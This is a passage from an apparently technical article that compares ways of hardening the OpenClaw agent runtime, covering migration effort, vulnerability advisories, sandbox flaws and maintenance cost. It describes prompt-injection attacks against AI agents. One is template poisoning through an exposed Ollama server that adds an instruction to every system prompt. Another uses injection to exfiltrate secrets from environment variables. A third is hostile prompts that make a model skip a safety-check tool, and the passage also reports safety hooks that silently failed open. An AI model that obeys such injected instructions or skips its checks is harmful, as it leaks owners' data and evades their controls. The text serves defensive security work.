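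According to NEAR AI, IronClaw works with Telegram, Slack, a web interface and webhooks, and it can run scheduled jobs. The older version needs a NEAR AI account and a PostgreSQL database, which the team would have to maintain and OpenClaw doesn't require. An undated post by ClawSouls reports that IronClaw's own feature list lists support for several separate agents, control of phones and some other OpenClaw functions as missing.

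The rebuilt IronClaw keeps its data in a new folder and doesn't use the older version's, so importing OpenClaw's memory into version 0.24 wouldn't by itself make it available in the current version. Before choosing IronClaw, a team should do a dry run with the release it intends to use.

Hermes, the runtime from Nous Research, can also import from OpenClaw. According to Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw*, the importer by default shows a preview, makes a backup, does not overwrite existing files and leaves out API keys unless the user asks for them. Leaving out the keys is sensible in any migration, since an old installation often holds credentials that nobody needs any more.

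### What enclawed removed and restored

The first version of enclawed, the hard fork of OpenClaw described earlier, gives a rough measure of how much compatibility can be lost to strict security. Metere deleted 78 modules from the high-trust enclaved flavour because they didn't fit its threat model. These modules connected OpenClaw to outside chat services and language models, including Discord, Telegram, Slack, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A team that talked to a Claude-based assistant through Slack would have lost its connections to both Slack and Claude.

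By May 2026, the open flavour included all 125 of OpenClaw's bundled extensions and one that Metere had added. Metere concluded that no practical constraint still justified staying with OpenClaw. The extension count doesn't support this, because Metere reports the full set only for the open flavour, which mostly issues warnings, and deleted the modules from the enclaved flavour.

The count of 126 also covers only what comes with the software, not extensions a team wrote or installed itself. An organisation considering the fork should list the extensions it uses and test them in the flavour it intends to run.

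### A worked migration

A small team might have ten skills, two channels (Telegram and WhatsApp) and a year of daily memory files. Six of the skills work only with files in the agent's workspace. Two call an outside web service, one runs a program installed on the host, and one depends on an OpenClaw plugin with no equivalent elsewhere.

The table counts the memory archive as one item, for a total of 13. "Test" means the item should work once it is in place. "Change" means someone must rewrite, reinstall or set up the item again, and then test it. The numbers are illustrative and based on the documentation and the assumptions about this team. Nobody has measured them.

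| Item | In-process overlay | NemoClaw | NanoClaw | IronClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 skills that use workspace files | Test | Test | Test | Change |
| 2 skills that call a web service | Test | Change | Change | Change |
| 1 skill that runs a host program | Test | Change | Change | Change |
| 1 skill that needs a plugin | Test | Change | Drop | Drop |
| Telegram | Test | Change | Change | Change |
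| WhatsApp | Test | Change | Change | Drop |
| Memory archive | Test | Test | Change | Test |
| **Test only** | **13** | **7** | **6** | **1** |
| **Change and test** | **0** | **6** | **6** | **10** |
| **Drop** | **0** | **0** | **1** | **2** |

The in-process overlay requires no changes to the existing deployment, but the team still has to test everything because a hook can block a legitimate tool call, as PRISM's false alarms show.

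NemoClaw and NanoClaw each require six changes, so for this team a wrapper isn't much easier to adopt than a replacement. Under NemoClaw, the team adds network rules for the two web services, puts the host program into the sandbox, reinstalls the plugin and reconnects both channels. If it follows NVIDIA's advice on experimental channels, it also drops WhatsApp. Under NanoClaw, the team moves the web services' keys to the vault, adds the host program to the container, reconnects the channels and reorganises a year of notes.

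IronClaw needs the most changes, mainly because we assume that the team must move every skill by hand. Six of the ten changes might take only a few minutes each if IronClaw can use the skills' instructions as they are. Rewriting a skill's program as a WASM tool could take longer than all the other changes together.

The result depends heavily on what the skills do. If all ten used only workspace files, NemoClaw would need two changes and NanoClaw three, and neither route would drop anything. If several depended on plugins, NemoClaw would be clearly more compatible. A team can find out which case applies by reading its skills and sorting them into these four groups, without installing anything.

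## Maintenance: following the upstream project and patching the protection

An agent hardened with an overlay needs three kinds of ongoing maintenance. The organisation has to install fixes for flaws that developers find in the runtime, repair the overlay if a new runtime version changes the hooks or files it depends on, and patch flaws in the overlay itself. A replacement runtime also needs fixes for its flaws. It has no separate overlay to break, but its releases can still remove settings and commands that a team uses.

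### Flaws in OpenClaw

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu sorted 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April by the part of OpenClaw they affect (*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, 2026). The table gives their counts. The last column is an inference from how OpenShell works, because they didn't test a sandbox.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share | Would an outside sandbox contain the damage? |
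|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 121 | 25.7% | Partly: an intruder still controls the agent and its permitted services |
| Messaging channels | 119 | 25.3% | Hardly: an impostor can use whatever the agent may use |
| Approval of commands | 77 | 16.4% | Mostly: an unapproved command runs inside the sandbox |
| Tools for files, web and browser | 69 | 14.7% | Mostly: the file and network limits still apply |
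| OpenClaw's own container sandbox | 39 | 8.3% | Mostly: the outer sandbox remains |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% | Partly: hostile code can still reach the agent's data |
| The model's context | 11 | 2.3% | Hardly: the sandbox doesn't judge text |
| Three other parts | 6 | 1.3% | Varies |

By this rough sorting, a sandbox would contain most of the damage from about 39% of the advisories and hardly any from about 28%.

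OpenShell limits what a flaw in OpenClaw can do but doesn't remove the flaw. A command that the owner never approved can still misuse the workspace and the permitted mail service, so the team needs OpenClaw's patch, though it may be able to wait for the next planned update. A channel flaw that lets a stranger pass as the owner is more urgent, because the sandbox doesn't distinguish between the two.

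The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 critical and 47 high-severity advisories. However, severity ratings can understate the danger of flaws used together. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three flaws that together let an attacker run commands on the host. Each was rated moderate or high, so a team that installed only critical fixes would have missed all three.

### Which fixes a fork or rewrite needs

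A hard fork such as enclawed-oss inherits OpenClaw's flaws, and its maintainers have to copy each fix. Metere changed very little of OpenClaw's existing code, so most fixes should merge without conflict. Delay is the greater risk, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw before the fork's users receive the fix.

A fork sometimes needs to copy more than the corrected lines from an upstream fix. OpenClaw used to let operators approve Telegram users by username, but someone else can claim a username after its owner gives it up. The fix accepts only Telegram's permanent numeric IDs. By itself, this would have locked out every legitimate user listed by username, so the maintainers also wrote a repair command that finds the right IDs, which a fork needs along with the fix.

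A rewrite such as IronClaw doesn't inherit OpenClaw's code, but anyone who connects it to chat platforms can repeat OpenClaw's mistakes. In the February part of the study, 13 of 35 channel advisories involved identifying users by names they can change. This mistake recurred across Telegram, Discord, Matrix and other platforms because OpenClaw had no shared code for checking identity.

Approving shell commands is another problem inherent to running an agent. OpenClaw tried to identify commands from their text, but the shell may interpret that text differently, and attackers found several unrelated ways to exploit the difference. IronClaw has had a similar flaw. The release notes for an early version, NEAR AI's *github nearai/ironclaw v0.2.0* (2026), list a fix for a destructive-command check that certain arguments could bypass.

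Other fixes matter only to some designs. OpenClaw added 691 lines to stop unsafe container settings, such as a mount that exposes the host's files. NanoClaw needs equivalent checks because it starts containers, but IronClaw's WASM tools don't. An organisation considering a replacement can ask its developers how they handle each kind of flaw in OpenClaw's advisories.

### When the runtime changes under an overlay

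The security company Knostic built openclaw-shield, a plugin meant to block destructive commands and keep secrets out of an agent's replies. Goldberg reports in *Building openclaw-shield* that the plugin's strongest layer had no effect, because OpenClaw 2026.1.30 let it register a handler for `before_tool_call` but never ran the handler. Only the development version contained the code to run it. The published release used 3 of the 14 hooks that OpenClaw defined at the time. Knostic's developers spent considerable time looking for the fault before realising that their gateway was running an older version than the source code they were reading.

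They tried two substitutes. The first put a security policy into the prompt, but the agent still deleted a file when a user asked it to. The second was a tool that the model was supposed to call before running a command. When the tool blocked the deletion, the model left the file alone. This worked better in their tests, but nothing forced the model to call the tool, and Goldberg acknowledges that a hostile prompt could cause the model to skip it.

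A third layer did run, but too late to give full protection. It removed passwords and personal data from tool results only when OpenClaw saved them, after the model had received the originals. The model could therefore repeat a password in its next reply, and the hook that might have caught this was also inactive.

OpenClaw now runs `before_tool_call`, so this gap has closed. But Knostic had to update the plugin several times, and Goldberg warned that without help from other developers it would stay effective for "mere days". That estimate comes from OpenClaw's most hectic period and from a post asking for contributors, so it is probably too pessimistic for a plugin today. A more lasting concern is that the plugin failed open and silently. The agent kept working without protection, which an operator could easily overlook. After each OpenClaw update, a team should ask the agent for a harmless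 action that the plugin ought to block and check that the plugin blocks it.

A sandbox is less exposed to this problem because Linux's controls over files and network connections change much more slowly than OpenClaw's hooks. But NemoClaw manages OpenClaw's settings, plugins and channels, so NVIDIA has to keep up with changes to those. NVIDIA also warns that NemoClaw's own configuration format and behaviour may change incompatibly between releases.

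Replacement runtimes can be just as unsettled. IronClaw's rebuild removed the old commands for MCP servers, memory, pairing, importing and logging in, according to NEAR AI's *github nearai/ironclaw ironclaw-v1.0.0-rc.1*. Moving from 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 required no migration steps, but a test release of 1.3.0 fixed a fault that made IronClaw crash repeatedly at start-up after an upgrade from 1.2, according to NEAR AI's *github nearai/ironclaw ironclaw-v1.3.0-rc.2* (2026).

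Some of these changes affect security directly. NEAR AI's *github nearai/ironclaw ironclaw-v1.2.0* announces the removal of lists restricting which Slack and Telegram channels could use the agent. Adding the bot to a channel now lets that channel use the agent, and previously saved lists have no effect. A team that relied on such a list now has to control who can add the bot, and would learn this only from the release notes.

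### Flaws in the protective code

On 25 August 2026 NVIDIA published a bulletin on 18 vulnerabilities in NemoClaw and OpenShell, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026). Two of the OpenShell flaws score 9.9 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026) describes the first, a sandbox escape, and CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) describes the second, which is in the interface that creates sandboxes. Two entries in Shodan's vulnerability database, *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-65082* and *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-65089*, cover flaws in NemoClaw commands. The table shows these four flaws and two more in OpenShell.

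| Component | Kind of flaw | Possible consequence | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell sandbox, up to version 0.0.33 | Uncontrolled search path | Escape from the sandbox | 9.9 |
| OpenShell's interface for creating sandboxes | Incomplete list of forbidden inputs | Code execution, higher privileges | 9.9 |
| OpenShell, when connected to a malicious gateway | Command injection | Code execution, stolen data | 8.8 |
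| OpenShell's rules for web requests, on Linux | Path traversal | Requests that bypass the policy | High |
| NemoClaw's status and log commands | Command injection | Code execution, stolen data | 7.8 |
| NemoClaw's migration command | Code injection by a local attacker | Code execution, stolen data | 7.0 |

The flaw in the web request rules undermines the path rules that the mail assistant's policy relies on. If the agent could bypass them, an operator who had removed the sending rule could not be sure that the assistant could only read mail.

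A well-maintained installation had fewer open flaws in August than the total of 18. The flaw in the status and log commands affected only versions up to 0.0.3, and NVIDIA had reached version 0.0.18 by late April. Users who updated regularly had been free of that flaw for about four months before they read about it.

Version 0.0.18 fixed a flaw that the stranger's e-mail in the running example could have exploited. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24222* (2026) records that NemoClaw failed to restrict some of the host's environment variables when it created a sandbox. A prompt injection could make the agent read these variables and send them out, including any passwords they contained. The flaw had a severity score of 8.6.

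These flaws don't justify running OpenClaw without a sandbox. An attacker who escapes from OpenShell reaches the host, where an unsandboxed OpenClaw would already be running. The escape therefore mainly removes the sandbox's protection, although it does more harm if the team relaxed other precautions because it trusted the sandbox. A flaw in the overlay's installer or supporting services is worse in one respect, because it can give an attacker a route that didn't exist before.

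Replacement runtimes also depend on other people's security code. IronClaw runs its WASM tools in Wasmtime, and NEAR AI's *github nearai/ironclaw ironclaw-v0.29.0* lists an update to Wasmtime in response to a security advisory. Users who switch from OpenClaw to IronClaw no longer need to follow OpenClaw's advisories, but NEAR AI has to follow Wasmtime's, and users have to install the updated IronClaw releases.

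### The exposed model server

One flaw listed in the August bulletin shows how an overlay can create a new route for attackers. NemoClaw can run a model on the user's own computer through Ollama, a program that serves models to other software. Ollama doesn't ask for a password and normally accepts connections only from the same computer. A sandbox can't reach it that way, so NemoClaw's set-up made Ollama listen on every network connection.

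*Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) found that this change also switched off one of Ollama's defences against malicious websites. An attacker's page could take control of the model server if the user visited it, and other devices on the local network could connect to the server directly. The set-up described Ollama as running on "localhost", so many users would have believed that only their own computer could reach it.

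Itach and Luz used this access to change the template that turns a conversation into text for the model, so that it added an instruction to every system prompt. OpenClaw could not detect or override the addition, which persisted across conversations. In their demonstration, the agent gave a normal answer, the user opened a web page, and the agent then answered the same question with a marker the attackers had chosen.

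OpenShell's limits on files and connections still applied, so an attacker couldn't use the poisoned model to search the owner's whole computer. But the model could misuse any permission the agent had. The mail assistant could have sent a private file without receiving the stranger's e-mail, and a filter that inspected only the mail would have found nothing.

Sources disagree on which versions are affected. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), NVIDIA scores the flaw 8.1 and lists NemoClaw for Linux as affected up to and including version 0.0.25, but the same data associates the fix with that version too. Network Security Magazine's *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) lists version 0.0.34 as affected on Windows and on WSL, the Linux environment inside Windows. It says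 version 0.0.35 contains a fix for macOS and Linux, and advises Windows users to restrict Ollama to the local computer themselves.

Given this conflict, the version number alone is poor evidence of safety. A team should install a release later than 0.0.35 and then check which network addresses the model server listens on. If the server was exposed, the team should also compare the model's template with a clean copy, because closing the port doesn't remove an instruction already in the template.

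### Release pace, support and disclosure

A team has to test more often when releases come faster, and it relies on the disclosure process to learn of flaws in time. NemoClaw has changed the fastest. OSV's *CVE-2026-24222* lists 17 versions before the April fix, so NVIDIA had released 18 within about six weeks of the launch, or about three a week.

| | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | IronClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
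| Maintainer | OpenClaw Foundation | NVIDIA | NEAR AI |
| Release pace | Sometimes daily in January; version 2.0 on 31 August | Three a week at first | 1.0.0 in July, 1.1.0 on 6 August, 1.3.0 later that month |
| Status | Stable, beta and development versions | Alpha | Stable versions, after a complete rebuild |
| How users learn of flaws | GitHub advisories, many without a CVE number | NVIDIA bulletins with CVE numbers | Some security fixes appear among other changes in the release notes |

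NVIDIA has the clearest disclosure process of the three. Researchers can report a flaw privately through its disclosure programme, by encrypted e-mail or through GitHub, and NVIDIA then publishes a bulletin. Its commitment to support is weaker. NVIDIA says its list of priorities for NemoClaw is not a "delivery commitment" or a "support promise", and its documentation from the spring told users not to run the software in production. An organisation that needs guaranteed response times can't assume it will get them just because the software comes from NVIDIA.

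NanoClaw's users depend on its developers, on Anthropic for Claude Code, and on Docker and Echo if they choose the optional parts. It helps that each supplier specialises in its part, but a team has to follow the security notices of every supplier it uses. A change to Claude Code can also affect NanoClaw, much as a change to OpenClaw affects a plugin.

The number of people who can approve and release a security fix is a more useful measure than the contributor total on a project's GitHub page. A project with hundreds of occasional contributors may still depend on two or three maintainers, and an urgent patch has to wait if they are away. An organisation can check who merged the last ten security fixes and how long each took.

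NVIDIA also supports Hermes and LangChain agents in NemoClaw, so a team that later stops using OpenClaw could keep the sandbox and much of its experience running it.

### Why few published flaws may mean little scrutiny

OpenClaw has far more published flaws than any of its competitors, but the number depends on how hard people have looked as well as on the quality of the code. Suppose reviewers find and publish 30 of the 100 flaws in one program and, after a less thorough search, 3 of the 60 in another. Judged by published flaws, the second program looks ten times as safe, but it still has 57 undiscovered flaws, compared with 70 in the first.

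Suwansathit and colleagues examined ten parts of OpenClaw. Three of them had no advisories in February but had six between them by mid-April. The researchers attribute the low counts to the novelty of these targets, not to an absence of risk, though some of the affected code may have been new. The total number of advisories also rose from 190 to 470 between the two counts, as more people joined the search and OpenClaw's disclosure process matured.

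Publication habits also affect the count. IronClaw's fix to its check for destructive commands appears in a list of ordinary fixes, so someone counting only advisories could easily miss it. NVIDIA announced 18 flaws in one day, which looks alarming but also lets users find out what was wrong.

A low advisory count can still reflect good code. Nanobot's small core, for example, leaves less room for mistakes than a large program does. But an organisation can't distinguish good code from neglected code without knowing how much review it has had. An independent audit, such as the one Trail of Bits carried out on OpenClaw, is better evidence than the number of advisories in a public register. A replacement that has never had such an audit deserves more caution than its short list of advisories suggests.

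### A yearly cost comparison

The table compares the estimated yearly work for the small team from the previous section under two options: running NemoClaw around OpenClaw, or moving to IronClaw. The hours are illustrative assumptions, and those for the initial move are spread over two years.

| Work | Assumption | Overlay: hours a year | Replacement: hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the runtime and test the skills | 24 updates, 2 hours each | 48 | 48 |
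| Update and test the overlay | 12 updates, 3 hours each | 36 | 0 |
| Repair what an update breaks | 5 hours each, 6 times with the overlay and 4 with the replacement | 30 | 20 |
| Maintain skills and connections that the team had to rewrite | 4 hours a month with the replacement | 0 | 48 |
| Initial move | 20 hours for the overlay, 80 for the replacement | 10 | 40 |
| **Total** | | **124** | **156** |

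On these assumptions, the overlay saves 32 hours a year. Keeping the system for longer wouldn't reverse the result. The initial move takes longer with the replacement, and after that the replacement still takes 116 hours a year, compared with 114 for the overlay.

If the team has to update NemoClaw twice a month instead of once, the overlay's total rises to 160 hours, and the replacement then takes slightly less work. Updates that frequent are quite possible, because NemoClaw is alpha software that once had three releases a week. The team can combine several ordinary releases into one update, but it can't safely postpone a fix for a sandbox escape.

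The amount of rewritten code matters even more. If the team's skills work on IronClaw almost unchanged and need less than 16 hours of upkeep a year, the replacement takes less maintenance time, even with monthly NemoClaw updates. If several skills need their own WASM tools, the overlay's advantage grows. A team can estimate the upkeep more accurately by moving one typical skill to the replacement and recording the hours it takes to keep it working through the next few releases.
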